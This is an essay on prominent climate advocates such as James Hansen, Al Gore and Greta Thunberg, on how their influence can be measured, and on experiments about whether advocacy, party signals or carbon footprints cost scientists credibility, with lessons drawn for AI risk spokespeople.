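# Public Faces of Climate Advocacy and What They Teach AI Safety Spokespeople

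## What a public face is, and how its effect can be measured

A public face of a cause is a person whom much of the public or the press identifies with it, whether or not anyone appointed them. Climate change has had several. AI risk (here, the danger that advanced AI causes large-scale harm, up to human extinction) has gained most of its public faces since 2023, and people who work on it have argued since then about what they can learn from climate advocacy. Much of that argument is about whole movements and parties. There is less evidence on the narrower question of what one well-known person adds.

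### The people

James Hansen, a physicist who directed a NASA climate institute in New York, told a US Senate committee in June 1988 that global warming had begun, and later campaigned against fossil fuels. Al Gore, a Democratic senator and then vice president of the United States, lost the 2000 presidential election and presented the 2006 documentary *An Inconvenient Truth*. Greta Thunberg was fifteen when she began skipping school in August 2018 to sit outside the Swedish parliament with a sign, and pupils in many countries copied her.

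Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio did much of the neural network research behind today's AI systems. Both began warning the public about those systems in 2023, Hinton after leaving Google. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind run companies that build the technology they warn about. All three signed a short statement on extinction risk in 2023. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, the physicist and campaigner Max Tegmark (2025) writes that he offered every head of a leading US AI company a second statement, against building superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and that none signed.

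Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who had warned about the dangers of AI for years before most people had heard of them, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares in 2025. In *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, Dahlgren pairs him with Thunberg as the person who uses the language of doom because somebody has to. PauseAI organises street protests, and Encode is a youth advocacy group. The independent senator Bernie Sanders and the Republican senators Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn have also taken up the dangers of AI, from different starting points.

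Hansen, Hinton and Bengio are scientist-advocates, which means they are working scientists who publicly urge action or a policy as well as report findings. "The planet is warming" is a finding and "Congress should tax carbon" is a policy recommendation, so a listener can accept one and reject the other. A listener who hears both from the same person may stop distinguishing them.

### Awareness, trust and action

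People who say that a campaigner "worked" can mean at least three things.

People who say a campaigner had an effect may mean that more people now know about the issue. The usual measure is salience, the amount of attention an issue gets from the press or the public at a given time. Researchers count news stories or web searches, or ask people to name the country's most important problem. *Was Partisanship Good for the Environmental Movement?* (Jeffrey Heninger, 2024) uses a cruder measure, how often phrases such as "acid rain" appear each year in a large collection of English-language books. None of these measures shows whether anybody agrees with the campaigner, since a scandal also raises salience.

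They may mean that the public trusts the speaker. Pollsters have to ask about trust separately from awareness, and trust can fall as awareness rises, because fame exposes the speaker to more people who will dislike them.

Or they may mean that governments acted. Policy uptake covers the bills, laws, treaties and official commitments that follow advocacy, whether or not the advocacy caused them. Heninger measured it for American environmental policy by taking the major statutes on two official lists, adding the amendments and precursors that Wikipedia gives for each, and grouping them all by presidential term. This is a reasonable way to count, but it gives a small amendment the same weight as a founding statute and doesn't show who deserves credit for either.

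Two mechanisms connect a speaker to these outcomes. A messenger effect is a difference in how people respond to the same message depending on who delivers it. A party cue is a signal in the news of where a party or its leaders stand, which voters use to form their own view. When a Democratic vice president warns about the climate, viewers learn about the climate and also about where Democrats stand. For a Republican viewer, the second is what political scientists call an out-party cue, a party cue from the side a voter opposes. That viewer may respond mainly to the cue and move away from the warning. Enough of those responses produce partisan polarization, a widening gap between the views of different parties' supporters on an issue. So one speech can raise salience, win the speaker trust among half the country, and make a law harder to pass.

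A field can also split without the involvement of political parties. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) cite climate change and the Covid pandemic as cases of damaging division, but in AI they worry about the divide between "AI Ethics" and "AI Safety", two camps whose members mostly want the technology handled more carefully.

### Why a famous advocate is hard to credit

Newspapers look for a person to interview when a subject is already in the news, so the same events raise both the advocate's fame and the public's concern. Hansen testified during a summer of heat and drought. Hinton left Google a few months after the release of ChatGPT. Yudkowsky's audience had grown far more than his message had changed. In Second Thoughts' 2023 blog essay *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, an imagined Yudkowsky complains that years of alarm had brought little attention, and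 the reply is that AI had risen sharply to prominence only in recent months. Lists of public faces also overstate the usual effect of testimony, because they leave out scientists who gave similar testimony in a cool, quiet year.

Comparing polls from before and after a public appearance can mislead, as an invented example shows. A hydrologist warns parliament about drought in June. In March, 40% of people in her region called drought a serious problem, and in September 52% do. The press credits her with the 12-point rise. But the summer was dry everywhere, and in a neighbouring region, where broadcasters ignored the hearing, the share rose from 41% to 51%. If opinion in the two regions would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the dry summer accounts for 10 points and the hydrologist for 12 − 10 = 2. With 1,000 people in each of the four polls, the 95% margin of error on that last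 figure is about 6 points either way, so her effect could plausibly be anything from a 4-point fall to an 8-point rise.

Most claims about real advocates rest on the first half of that example, without the neighbouring region.

A long time series is better than two polls. With monthly readings of news coverage and opinion, a researcher can see whether concern was already climbing before the speech, whether it fell back afterwards, and whether it tracks something else, such as temperature or unemployment. A series can't easily separate two explanations that predict the same curve. Heninger found that fewer major environmental laws passed once the issue had become partisan, and he blames partisanship. Michael Goff, commenting on the post in 2026, thought it just as likely that opponents had learned how to fight such laws by the 1980s, and one decline in one country isn't enough evidence to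 decide between the two explanations.

Another approach is to survey people who know the figure and compare them with people who don't. This is inexpensive and can show that an activist's admirers are more willing to act, but not that the activist made them so, because people who already care about an issue are the most likely to have heard of its champions. Adjusting for age, education and party reduces this problem, but only for traits the survey measured. Interviewing the same people before and after they first hear of the figure would help much more, but the first interviews must take place before anyone knows who will become famous.

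Survey experiments directly test whether a speaker or message changes people's answers. Researchers show randomly chosen groups the same message under different names, or different messages under the same name, and compare the answers. Because the groups are random, a reliable difference between them is an effect of the speaker or the message. But the setting is artificial. Respondents read a text they would have scrolled past, hear no reply from the other side, and answer within minutes. Nearly everyone in the sample also formed a view of celebrities like Thunberg or Gore long before the study, so the experiment measures the effect of one more exposure to a familiar person, and no survey can show what opinion would be if that person had never appeared.

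In a field experiment, a campaign runs advertisements with a given messenger in randomly chosen districts, and researchers then compare survey answers, petition signatures or votes there with those in the other districts. People see the message in ordinary life, among their other news, so an effect found this way deserves more weight. But researchers must be able to withhold the message from some people, as they can when a local pastor or a retired general appears in an online advertisement. They therefore can't use this method to measure the effect of a teenager who is on front pages around the world.

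None of these designs works for governments, which are too few to randomise. Studies of policy uptake instead rely on the kind of evidence historians use: who drafted the bill, whom the drafters had met, how members voted, what they said at the time, and whether the same bill was already moving before the advocate arrived. This evidence can rule out some accounts of influence, but it rarely gives a numerical estimate.

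### The published arguments about climate and AI

The most developed claim is that AI advocates should keep their cause from becoming partisan, as climate did. Heninger makes it in *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism*, a 2024 post for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. He argues that the partisanship was avoidable, since the environment was a bipartisan cause in the United States in the 1980s and still is in some other countries. He says environmental groups befriended rising Democrats but didn't court rising Republicans, then adopted their allies' positions on unrelated issues. He therefore advises AI advocates to find allies in both parties, stay silent on other issues, keep findings separate from policy demands, and avoid putting forward weak bills that lose. He blames fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks more than the campaigners,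 and warns that generalising from a single movement is risky.

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* turns this into a rule for individuals. The more public someone's role, the more of their other causes should "stay in the drawer". The essay gives the example of an astronomer who has found an asteroid that may hit the Earth and who tweets about zoning between television appearances. Viewers conclude that the asteroid can't be so serious. According to the essay, AI advocates have to do politics because they want laws and treaties, but each opinion they voice on housing or the Middle East reduces the whole movement's credibility with people who don't share it. Readers disagreed in the comments, and one thought that the left was the natural ally and that the movement had missed a chance by courting both sides.

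Other advice puts organisations ahead of personalities. Second Thoughts credits many of the well-made provisions in the Inflation Reduction Act, the large American climate law of 2022, to groups that had spent years on policy design and on relationships with politicians and their staff. It advises AI advocates to start building such groups before they know exactly what to ask for. It also recommends hopeful messages and a broad coalition that includes both people who worry about spam and people who worry about extinction.

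Writers disagree about whether the organisations should form a popular movement. In Waging Nonviolence (2025), a writer from Social Change Lab, which studies protest, observes that local fights over AI have not yet joined into anything like the climate movement. *Notes from the other existential risk*, a 2026 essay by someone who has spent a career on climate, argues that the missing movement is the gap most worth filling, because floods and heatwaves produced little change when nobody kept up the pressure afterwards. Anton Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), argues against building one because useful AI policy keeps changing, and a crowd that has rallied behind one demand can't easily switch to another. He also warns that anti-corporate or environmental causes could take the movement over, and that opponents could dismiss real public concern as manufactured. He grants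 that research on environmental protest finds that radicals can help moderates if the public sees the two as distinct, but he doubts that the public would see them that way in the case of AI. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* adds a practical doubt, since striking screenwriters, neighbours of a data centre and researchers who write about the singularity have little in common.

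Several of these writers advise choosing messengers by audience. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* calls for champions on the left and on the right, and for reasons that each side already finds natural. Leicht is hostile to a mass movement but likes narrow groups that speak credibly for one constituency, and he names Encode as the model. *Notes from the other existential risk* considers what listeners worry about, citing an Anthropic survey in which 64% of respondents worried about job loss and 27% about AI that escapes human control. It suggests that AI advocates may be leading with what frightens experts, as climate advocates did.

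Some people, mostly in forum discussions of AI strategy, object that climate polarization is largely American and had little effect on the outcome. Global Dashboard's *If the politics of climate change end up polarised, is that so bad?* gives the standard counterexample of Britain, which had cross-party agreement on net zero and emissions 44% below their 1990 level. The Conservative leadership abandoned the 2050 target in 2025, after that piece appeared. The piece also reports that a growing number of activists found the consensus too cosy and wanted clearer differences between the parties. A commenter under *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* makes a similar point about polarization, citing Reform UK, a right-wing party whose prospective voters split almost evenly over climate action. Heninger, however, cites the same foreign cases as proof that American campaigners could have done better.

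The two sides also disagree about how similar the problems are. *Notes from the other existential risk* lists differences that make AI advocacy easier in one respect and harder in others: only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI, while billions of people emit carbon, but AI is promoted as a possible way to cure cancer, as coal never was, and climate advocates had decades to assemble a scientific consensus. Second Thoughts adds that warming, unlike AI risk, can be measured with a thermometer. It also notes that for much of the climate movement's history few people in the fossil fuel industry acknowledged the problem, whereas many AI developers openly say their technology is dangerous, so Altman, Amodei and Hassabis have no close counterpart in the climate debate.

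For this objection, the most important difference between climate and AI is price. Those who think polarization did little harm usually point to cheap solar panels and batteries, which spread whether or not legislators agreed. Second Thoughts considers it unlikely that safe AI will ever have a similar price advantage over unsafe AI. If that is correct, AI advocates depend on legislatures more than climate advocates turned out to, and a spokesperson who loses them one party's votes does more damage.

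## James Hansen: a government scientist who testified and then campaigned

James Hansen testified about global warming to the Senate's energy committee in November 1987 and again on 23 June 1988. His message was much the same both times, but only the June hearing made him famous. His case is therefore a better test than most of how much a spokesperson's prominence depends on the person and how much on the circumstances.

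### Two hearings

Hansen was already better known than most climate scientists. In 1981 he sent a forthcoming paper to Walter Sullivan, the science writer of the *New York Times*, a few days before publication. Sullivan's story put the greenhouse effect, the trapping of heat by carbon dioxide and other gases, on the newspaper's front page for the first time. In *Interview of James Hansen* (2000), by the historian Spencer Weart, Hansen recalled that an official at the Department of Energy had promised to take over his research funding, but after the publicity the official's successor gave him nothing. He also recalled that Congress first invited him to testify, in 1982, simply because his work had been in the newspapers.

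In November 1987 Hansen's group told the committee that major greenhouse climate changes were "a certainty". The day was rainy and reporters took little notice. Afterwards Hansen talked with the environmental lobbyist Rafe Pomerance and a committee staff member about holding the next hearing in summer, when people would be thinking about heat. Senator Timothy Wirth, a Colorado Democrat, and his staff arranged one for June.

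By then much of the United States was in severe drought, and the Mississippi had fallen so low that barges couldn't move. By Hansen's account in *1988* (2021), a draft chapter of a memoir, he wrote his statement by hand in a hotel the night before the hearing and finished it during a NASA meeting the next morning. There, Ichtiaque Rasool, the agency's chief Earth scientist, remarked that no respectable scientist would claim to have already detected human-made warming. Hansen replied that he knew one who was about to. That afternoon Wirth moved him to the front of the witness list in case the television crews left early.

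Hansen told Weart that the content had changed little since his earlier testimony, although several more warm years and a better climate model had made the case clearer. His wording in June was stronger. In Frontline's *James Hansen* (2007), an interview for American public television, he attributed the attention to his use of the figure "99 percent". Two hearings aren't enough to separate the effect of the wording from that of the weather. But blunt language evidently wasn't enough by itself, because the geochemist Wallace Broecker told senators in January 1987 that harsh changes were coming whatever laws they passed, and the newspapers, which were covering a winter storm, didn't quote him.

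### Was the room deliberately overheated?

The popular story that Wirth's staff sabotaged the air conditioning came from Wirth, who later withdrew it. He had said in 2007 that they opened all the windows the night before the hearing. In 2015 the *Washington Post* fact-checked a speech in which John Kerry, then secretary of state, described the hearing. Fox News' *Kerry accused of exaggerating role as senator in early global warming hearings* reported that the check found Kerry had probably not attended and some often-told details of the day were false.

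*The Parrot and the Igloo Notes*, the source notes to David Lipsky's history of climate denial, keeps the original version of the windows story because Wirth volunteered it and took it back only after climate sceptics had begun to cite it as proof of manipulation. That is a fair reason to suspect the retraction, but the only evidence for the story is Wirth's own account, which he gave nineteen years after the event and has since withdrawn. This is too weak a basis for repeating the story as fact. The room would have been hot anyway, because the temperature outside was 98°F or 101°F, depending on the account, and the crowd sat under two banks of television lights.

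Accounts differ on how the date was chosen. The *Post* concluded that a bill's timetable had determined it and that the heat was a coincidence. But David Harwood, who worked for Wirth, told Grist (2008) that they had tried to figure out when Washington would be really hot. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider wrote in 1989 that Wirth had picked the anniversary of the hottest day ever recorded in the city. Schneider's version can't be quite right, since Washington's record of 106°F dates from July and August of other years. The wish for a summer hearing is well supported, by Hansen among others, though nobody could have planned for it to coincide with the drought.

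### What the 99% covered

In his statement in *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change* (1988), the transcript of the hearing, Hansen concluded that the Earth was warmer than at any time since measurements began, and that the warming was large enough to attribute to the greenhouse effect "with a high degree of confidence". He also concluded that the greenhouse effect was already large enough to begin changing the odds of summer heat waves.

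The 99% figure applies to one step in the argument for the middle conclusion. Global temperature varies from year to year, and the standard deviation, or typical size of that variation, was 0.13°C around the 1950 to 1980 average. By 1988 the temperature was about 0.4°C above that average, or roughly three standard deviations. If the variation follows a bell curve, chance alone should produce a year that warm about once in 700 years. Hansen used a more cautious figure, a chance of about 1%, so he said he was 99% confident that the warming was a real trend.

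A real trend could still have a natural cause. Hansen used other evidence to attribute the warming to greenhouse gases. Climate models predicted warming of about this size, and the stratosphere was cooling while the surface warmed, as it should if greenhouse gases were the cause. He gave no percentage for this attribution, and told the senators that the detailed pattern was "at best just beginning to emerge". A critic could therefore accept the 99% figure and reject the attribution, for instance because 30 years of data provide little evidence about natural swings that take a century.

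Journalists combined the two claims. Philip Shabecoff's front-page story in the *New York Times* reported that Hansen was 99% certain that carbon dioxide and other artificial gases had caused the warming. The report that the Associated Press (2018) republished for the thirtieth anniversary correctly says that Hansen didn't blame the drought on the greenhouse effect, but it puts the chance that he was wrong about the cause of the warming at 1%. Twenty years after the testimony, Craig (2008) also applied the 99% to droughts and heat waves, in an article for the magazine of Columbia University, where Hansen taught.

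Oddly, Hansen's memoir singles out Shabecoff's article as one of the few accurate ones. He complains that most stories had him blaming the drought on the greenhouse effect, when he had told the committee that "we cannot blame a specific drought on the greenhouse effect". But in the same sentence he said that the greenhouse effect made heat and drought more likely in the Southeast and Midwest, and crops were dying in the Midwest. I think any viewer that June would have found it hard to distinguish the two statements.

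Three days later he took two large coloured dice onto a Sunday television programme. Red sides stood for hot summers. The die for the climate of 1951 to 1980 had two red sides out of six, and the die for the end of the century had four.

### Awareness, coverage and bills

The usual figures for public awareness are 38% of American adults in 1981 and 58% in September 1988. Weart's *The Public and Climate Change Since 1980* (American Institute of Physics, 2026) traces the 38% to an Opinion Research Corporation poll of May 1981 and the 58% to a survey by the firm Kane, Parsons for *Parents* magazine. A poll for the Union of Concerned Scientists found 79% in late 1989. Grist gives 68% for the months after the hearing, but it names no poll and none of the surveys in Weart's notes has that figure, so 58% is the better figure for that period.

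Hansen probably deserves credit for only part of the 20-point rise, because Weart also writes that roughly half the public already knew of the problem when the summer began. If so, about 12 of the 20 points came before the hearing and 8 after it. The drought, the fires in Yellowstone National Park and a summer of magazine covers also contributed to those 8 points, and the figure itself is rough because the polls came from different firms.

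Concern seems to have risen as well. Around New Year 1988, 33% of respondents to a Roper poll called the greenhouse effect very serious, ranking it 24th of 28 environmental hazards. In September, 53% of voters in another poll called it extremely or very serious. The samples and answer options differed, so the 20-point gap is only a rough measure of the change. None of these polls measured trust in Hansen.

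The evidence on press coverage is better. Until 1987, five major American newspapers each printed about two articles a year on global climate change. In 1988 they printed about twenty each. Coverage fell when the weather cooled but settled well above its old level. Environmental groups that had taken only occasional interest in warming made it a main issue. Between 1985 and 1991 the media mentioned or quoted Hansen on the issue more than twice as often as anyone else. The drought was already a big story before he spoke, so his most defensible claim to have changed something in 1988 is probably that he gave reporters a scientist who would connect the weather to the climate on the record.

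Members of Congress introduced about 32 climate bills that year, and according to Grist none became law. The Global Change Research Act, which became law in 1990, set up a federal research programme and regular national assessments but didn't limit emissions.

Hansen's testimony deserves less credit for what happened abroad. A conference in Toronto that called for a 20% cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005 opened four days after the hearing, so its organisers had planned it long before. More reporters attended than expected, possibly because of Hansen. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, first met that November, but officials had begun planning it in 1987. German physicists had warned of climate catastrophe in 1986. All of this contributed to the climate treaty of 1992, and it would have been under way even if Hansen had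 not testified.

The hearing did not split the parties either. Pete Domenici, a Republican, kept the discussion going while other senators left to vote. When Hansen's testimony angered the White House the following year, another Republican senator, John Heinz, defended him to the president's chief of staff. In the early 1980s, before most people had heard of Hansen, views on warming had begun to follow views on government regulation.

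### Fellow scientists object

Many climate scientists thought Hansen had gone too far, and some respected ones said so publicly. Syukuro Manabe, who testified at the same hearing and put Hansen's charts on the projector for him, did not claim that human-made warming had already begun. Jerome Namias, an eminent weather forecaster, was furious about Hansen's comments on the drought, which Namias insisted had no connection at all with the greenhouse effect. Broecker telephoned from a meeting of the National Academy of Sciences to ask Hansen for a written clarification that might calm Namias. Hansen suspected that his election to the academy was at stake, but he refused because he disagreed with Namias and feared that admitting even a small flaw would become the news. He later conceded that he should not have speculated about how the oceans steer regional weather, which his model represented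 poorly.

Weart's history finds less fault with what Hansen explicitly said than with his combative tone and the media's reaction. Hansen told Frontline that he hadn't really gone beyond the consensus, only beyond "what scientists were willing to say". Some colleagues may have agreed with him privately, but Manabe's caution looks like disagreement about the evidence.

Schneider, who gave far more interviews than Hansen and had his own doubts about the claim of detection, wrote in 1988 that it was hard "to find the balance between being effective and being honest". A twenty-second television spot has no room for caveats, and a scientist who insists on them doesn't get the spot. Opponents have quoted Schneider's remark ever since as a confession that climate scientists exaggerate.

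In his defence, Schneider said they had left off the ending. In a fuller version, which *Discover* magazine printed in 1989, he added that he hoped this meant being both. He thought a scientist could manage it by choosing metaphors that convey both risk and uncertainty, and by setting out the caveats in articles and books for anyone who wanted them. Hansen's dice were a good metaphor of this kind, but they also show the method's limits, because they appeared on only one programme, after most of the newscasts had already blamed the drought on the greenhouse effect. Schneider worried that the public would dismiss climate science when the next cold, wet season came. Experiments testing whether advocacy damages scientists' credibility came much later.

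### How the 1988 projections held up

Hansen showed the senators three projections. Scenario A assumed that greenhouse gases would keep increasing at an accelerating rate, scenario B assumed slower growth, and scenario C assumed cuts so drastic that the gases would stop accumulating by 2000. Each projection combines a guess about future emissions with a climate model's calculation of the resulting warming, and only the calculation tests the model.

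In 2000 the climatologist Patrick Michaels claimed that Hansen had exaggerated the warming by 450%. Michaels had used only scenario A, while actual greenhouse gas levels had followed scenario B most closely. According to Weart's notes, scenario B matched measured temperatures until 2005, then ran well ahead of them, and temperatures came close to it again after 2015. In 2018 Gavin Schmidt wrote on RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, that the projections had "stood up remarkably well". Schmidt had succeeded Hansen as head of the same NASA institute, so he is a friendly judge, but anyone can repeat the comparison with public temperature data. Warming has run somewhat below scenario B, partly because the ozone treaty of 1987 cut chlorofluorocarbons, which also trap heat, and partly because the model probably overstated how strongly the planet responds to greenhouse gases.

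The evidence that Hansen was right came too late to matter much in early policy fights. When Michaels made his claim, there were only twelve years of temperatures to check it against. Being right has helped Hansen with journalists, who return to him on anniversaries, but there is no sign that it influenced voters. He told Frontline in 2007 that the gap between what scientists understood and what the public knew had grown.

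### From NASA scientist to protester

After testifying again in 1989, Hansen left public life for about fifteen years. He disliked television, and passed interview requests to Schneider and to Michael Oppenheimer, another climate scientist. He quarrelled with officials of both parties. In 1989 the White House budget office altered his written testimony, and he asked Al Gore, who was chairing the hearing, to question him about the changes so that he could disown them. During the Clinton administration he annoyed Gore by refusing his request for maps of future rainfall and drought, because he didn't trust his model to produce them. Nor did he simply prefer the most alarming number. In 2000 he told Weart that the UN panel's scenarios assumed much faster growth in greenhouse gases than was actually happening.

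He returned to campaigning in the mid-2000s. In 2004 he announced that he would vote for John Kerry, the Democratic presidential candidate, though he was a registered independent and would have preferred the Republican John McCain. Critics used the announcement against him. In late 2005 he gave a speech warning that the climate was close to a tipping point, and NASA's press office began to require approval for his talks, his interviews and his institute's web postings. Most of the orders came by telephone, with a warning of "dire consequences". Hansen sent a written account to Andrew Revkin of the *New York Times*. After Revkin's article, NASA's administrator declared that the agency's scientists could say what they believed, provided they labelled policy views as personal. Other government scientists had similar complaints, and the Los Angeles Times (2007) reported on a House inquiry into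 political control over what federal scientists told the press.

The attempt to quieten Hansen gave him a bigger audience and clearer permission to speak, which he used. Police arrested him twice while he still ran the NASA institute, in 2009 at a protest against mountaintop coal mining in West Virginia and in 2011 outside the White House at a protest against the Keystone XL oil pipeline. He retired from NASA in 2013 to campaign.

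His policies fit neither party. He wants the government to charge fossil fuel companies a rising carbon fee and divide all the revenue equally among residents, but Congress has never adopted this. He opposed the 2009 cap-and-trade bill, which the Environmental Defense Fund and other large green groups supported. In 2013 he and three other climate scientists published an open letter urging environmentalists to accept nuclear power. He came closest to a victory on the Keystone XL pipeline, whose permit President Biden cancelled in 2021, but landowners, tribes and thousands of other protesters had fought it too.

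Hansen is again at odds with many of his colleagues, and may be either ahead of them or wrong. In a 2025 paper, he and his co-authors argued that global warming had accelerated, partly because cleaner shipping fuel had removed pollution that reflected sunlight. They also put climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, at about 4.5°C, against the UN panel's best estimate of 3°C. Michael Mann and other climate scientists disagree, and say recent warming is within the range that standard models predicted. The dispute was still going on in 2026. Hansen's record since 1988 is a reason to take him seriously, but it supports him least on climate sensitivity, because most scientists now think his 1988 model's figure of about 4.2°C was too high.

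## Whether advocacy costs scientists public trust

Many of Hansen's colleagues believed that a scientist who campaigns loses the public's trust, but for 25 years after his testimony hardly anyone tested the idea. John Kotcher met it at first hand during four years as a communications officer at the National Academy of Sciences. He and four colleagues at George Mason University in Virginia ran an experiment on it, which they published in 2017 as *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?*

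### An invented scientist and six Facebook posts

In the summer of 2014 the researchers showed 1,235 American adults a short biography of Dr Dave Wilson, a fictional climate scientist, and one of six versions of a Facebook post in which he promoted an interview he had given. The plainest version reported that carbon dioxide in the air had recently passed 400 parts per million. A second described the risks of climate change, a third set out the pros and cons of several policies, and a fourth called for a strong effort without saying what kind. The last two each named a specific policy: strict limits on carbon emissions from coal power plants in one, and more nuclear power plants in the other.

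Five of the posts, including the one about coal, did not measurably harm Wilson's credibility. Only the nuclear post lowered it, and Eos, a magazine for Earth scientists, described the drop as slight. A later experiment, reported in *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support* (Attari, Krantz and Weber, 2019), gives a better idea of the size. It had a fictional researcher recommend various policies and scored his credibility from −1 to +1. Recommending nuclear power lowered his score by about 0.07 points.

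Wilson's advocacy didn't change what people thought of scientists in general. It also didn't change their support for research funding, according to a summary from Massey University in New Zealand.

Kotcher's team suspected that the choice of policy mattered more than the act of endorsing one, since nuclear power was fairly unpopular with Americans. That is plausible, but the experiment included only two specific policies, and readers may have been surprised to hear a climate scientist recommend nuclear power. The finding of "no measurable harm" is also limited by sample size. About 206 people read each post, so two posts had to differ by roughly a fifth of the typical spread in people's ratings before the researchers could rule out chance. The experiment could have missed a smaller loss of trust, and a scientist who campaigns for twenty years may suffer many such losses.

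Simon Donner, a climate scientist at the University of British Columbia, wrote a commentary to accompany the study. He welcomed the result in the publisher's announcement, *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* (2017), but said it should "not be mistaken as a green light" for scientists to speak without thinking about the repercussions for themselves, their audience and the scientific community.

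Wilson's circumstances were also favorable. One of Kotcher's co-authors pointed out in The Conversation that participants saw only Wilson's post, which he could word as he liked, and not the interview itself. He was an older white man, as many people expect a scientist to be, and a woman or a nonwhite scientist might have had less freedom to advocate. He never wrote an opinion column, spoke at a rally or got arrested, as Hansen did. Conservatives found him less credible than other people did whether or not he advocated anything, so staying silent would have gained him little with them.

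Surveys that ask directly about advocacy have found similar results. In a study published in 2021, Viktoria Cologna's team at ETH Zurich surveyed about 900 people in the United States and Germany. Most respondents in both countries wanted climate scientists to be more politically engaged than they already were, one of the team reported in Scientific American. People can approve of engagement in general and still discount a particular scientist who engages. Messling, Lu and van Eck (2025) report in *Advocacy* that Cologna's group found no damage to scientists' credibility or trustworthiness. The effect they report on perceived objectivity was more mixed, so a listener may well think a scientist is honest and competent but has taken a side.

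A 2024 study by Post and Bienzeisler, cited by Messling and colleagues, suggests that people trust climate scientists more when the scientists present policies as options rather than as things that must be done. That wording has a drawback for campaigners, who usually want a particular policy adopted.

Messling and colleagues also interviewed 47 climate experts in the United States and Britain. Some objected to advocacy for reasons that had little to do with public opinion, worrying that political commitments would bias research or that scientists would use their authority on subjects outside their expertise. Others thought they had a duty to warn people. Experiments on the public cannot show whether political commitments bias research, because the public might not notice the bias.

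### Policies and party allegiance

Scientists who reveal a party leaning do worse than Wilson did. In *Politicized Scientists*, a University of Warwick working paper, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) asked 1,700 Americans to rate invented academics. The profiles varied in seniority, university, field, gender and political leaning, and the researchers conveyed the leaning with posts based on real tweets. Respondents rated politically neutral academics as the most credible.

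| Leaning of the academic | Credibility, compared with a neutral academic | Willingness to read the academic's opinions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong Republican | 39% lower | 42% lower |
| Moderate Republican | 9% lower | 8% lower |
| Moderate Democrat | 7% lower | 4.5% lower |
| Strong Democrat | 11% lower | 10.7% lower |

The researchers got the same main results from a second sample of 2,000 people, but these results are averages, and ratings differed by respondents' party. Democrats rated neutral and Democratic academics about equally and Republican academics lower. Republicans preferred moderately Republican academics and rated Democratic academics lower than even the most strongly Republican ones. So an academic who leans Democratic keeps the trust of Democrats but loses trust among Republicans, who are most of the people left to persuade in the American climate debate.

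A left-leaning scientist who judges her reputation by how reporters treat her may underestimate how much her politics reduce her credibility with other audiences. When Alabrese and colleagues showed similar profiles to 135 journalists, many of them liberal, the journalists rated Republican academics 33% less credible than neutral ones. They rated Democrats only 5% less credible, and that 5% difference could be due to chance.

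Disclosing a party leaning damages trust in a scientist more than calling for limits on coal does. Listeners can judge a policy recommendation on its merits, and they expect someone who studies warming to have views on coal. They learn nothing about the climate from her party allegiance, but it gives sceptical listeners a reason to attribute everything else she says, including her findings, to partisan motives.

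In a further task, Alabrese and colleagues tried to separate the effect of sharing politically charged research from the effect of signalling a political side. The profiles were all of economists, and varied in whether the economist did each of these things. Republicans found economists less credible for sharing research that clashed with their own politics, even without a political signal. A left-leaning signal increased this loss of credibility, and a right-leaning signal reduced it.

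In practice, it is hard to separate policy advocacy from party politics. When the same researchers counted political posts by nearly 98,000 American academics on Twitter, they included climate action as one of five political topics, along with abortion, immigration, redistribution and racial equality. About 44% of the academics had taken a side on at least one of these topics between 2016 and 2022, compared with 7% of other American users. Kotcher's participants rated all six of Wilson's posts as more scientific than political, but that was in 2014, and they might not say the same of a post about a coal limit now. The studies also used different methods. The Warwick participants rated several profiles in a row, which draws attention to whatever varies between them, so the Warwick figures probably exaggerate how much an occasional political post matters to an ordinary reader.

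### Carbon footprints and the charge of hypocrisy

Critics who can't fault a climate scientist's evidence can still question his flights and heating bill, as Al Gore's critics did his house. In an experiment by Attari and colleagues, 3,646 Americans read about a talk by a leading climate researcher. He advised his audience to fly less, take public transport and use less energy at home, and then recommended one of six policies. At the end, someone asked about his own energy use. In half the versions he had a modest home with a low energy bill, and in the rest he had a large home with a high bill and had not yet bought efficient appliances or switched to a green supplier.

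The frugal researcher scored +0.51 for credibility and the extravagant one +0.07. That gap of 0.44 is about six times the loss of credibility from recommending nuclear power. Support for five of the six policies was also lower with the extravagant researcher, by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale. For renewable energy, the most popular policy, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

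The credibility figure is less dramatic than it looks. Two of the six statements participants rated were about the researcher's conduct, asking whether his behaviour was consistent with his advice and whether he had good reasons for it. Careful readers of the extravagant version should have marked him down on the first. Each statement can move the total by up to 0.33 points, so those two could in principle account for the whole gap even if no participant doubted his climate science. The policy question is better evidence because it came first and didn't mention his conduct. The effect there is real but modest, about a twentieth of the scale.

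The sample is another reason for caution, because the participants were paid online volunteers, of whom 40% called themselves liberal and only 14% conservative. But the team had found the same pattern in two earlier surveys, among people who cared about climate change and people who didn't. They also cite a study of campaigns for home solar panels, in which advocates who had installed panels themselves persuaded many more of their neighbours to buy them than advocates who hadn't. Those neighbours made real purchases, which partly addresses the objection that survey answers may not match what people do.

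Participants judged the researcher on his present habits more than his past ones. In a second experiment, with 1,772 people, some read that he used to waste energy but had since changed his lighting and thermostat, or had moved to a smaller house with solar panels. His credibility recovered to roughly the level of someone who had always been frugal. In Indiana University's announcement of the earlier surveys, *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible* (2016), Attari said that climate researchers, including herself and her two co-authors, needed to make strong efforts to reduce their own footprints.

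Advocates don't become more persuasive by going beyond moderate changes to their own lifestyle. In *Credibility, communication, and climate change*, Sparkman and Attari (2020) described a fictional advocate, Katherine Branner, who promoted a renewable electricity plan either as a scientist giving a talk or as a neighbour. In the version with the most sustainable lifestyle, she was in the top 1% for energy efficiency, never flew, and ate no meat or cheese. She was no more persuasive in this version, and if anything slightly less so, than when she had signed up for the plan and only cut down on meat and flights. She was least persuasive when she had done none of this, especially as a scientist.

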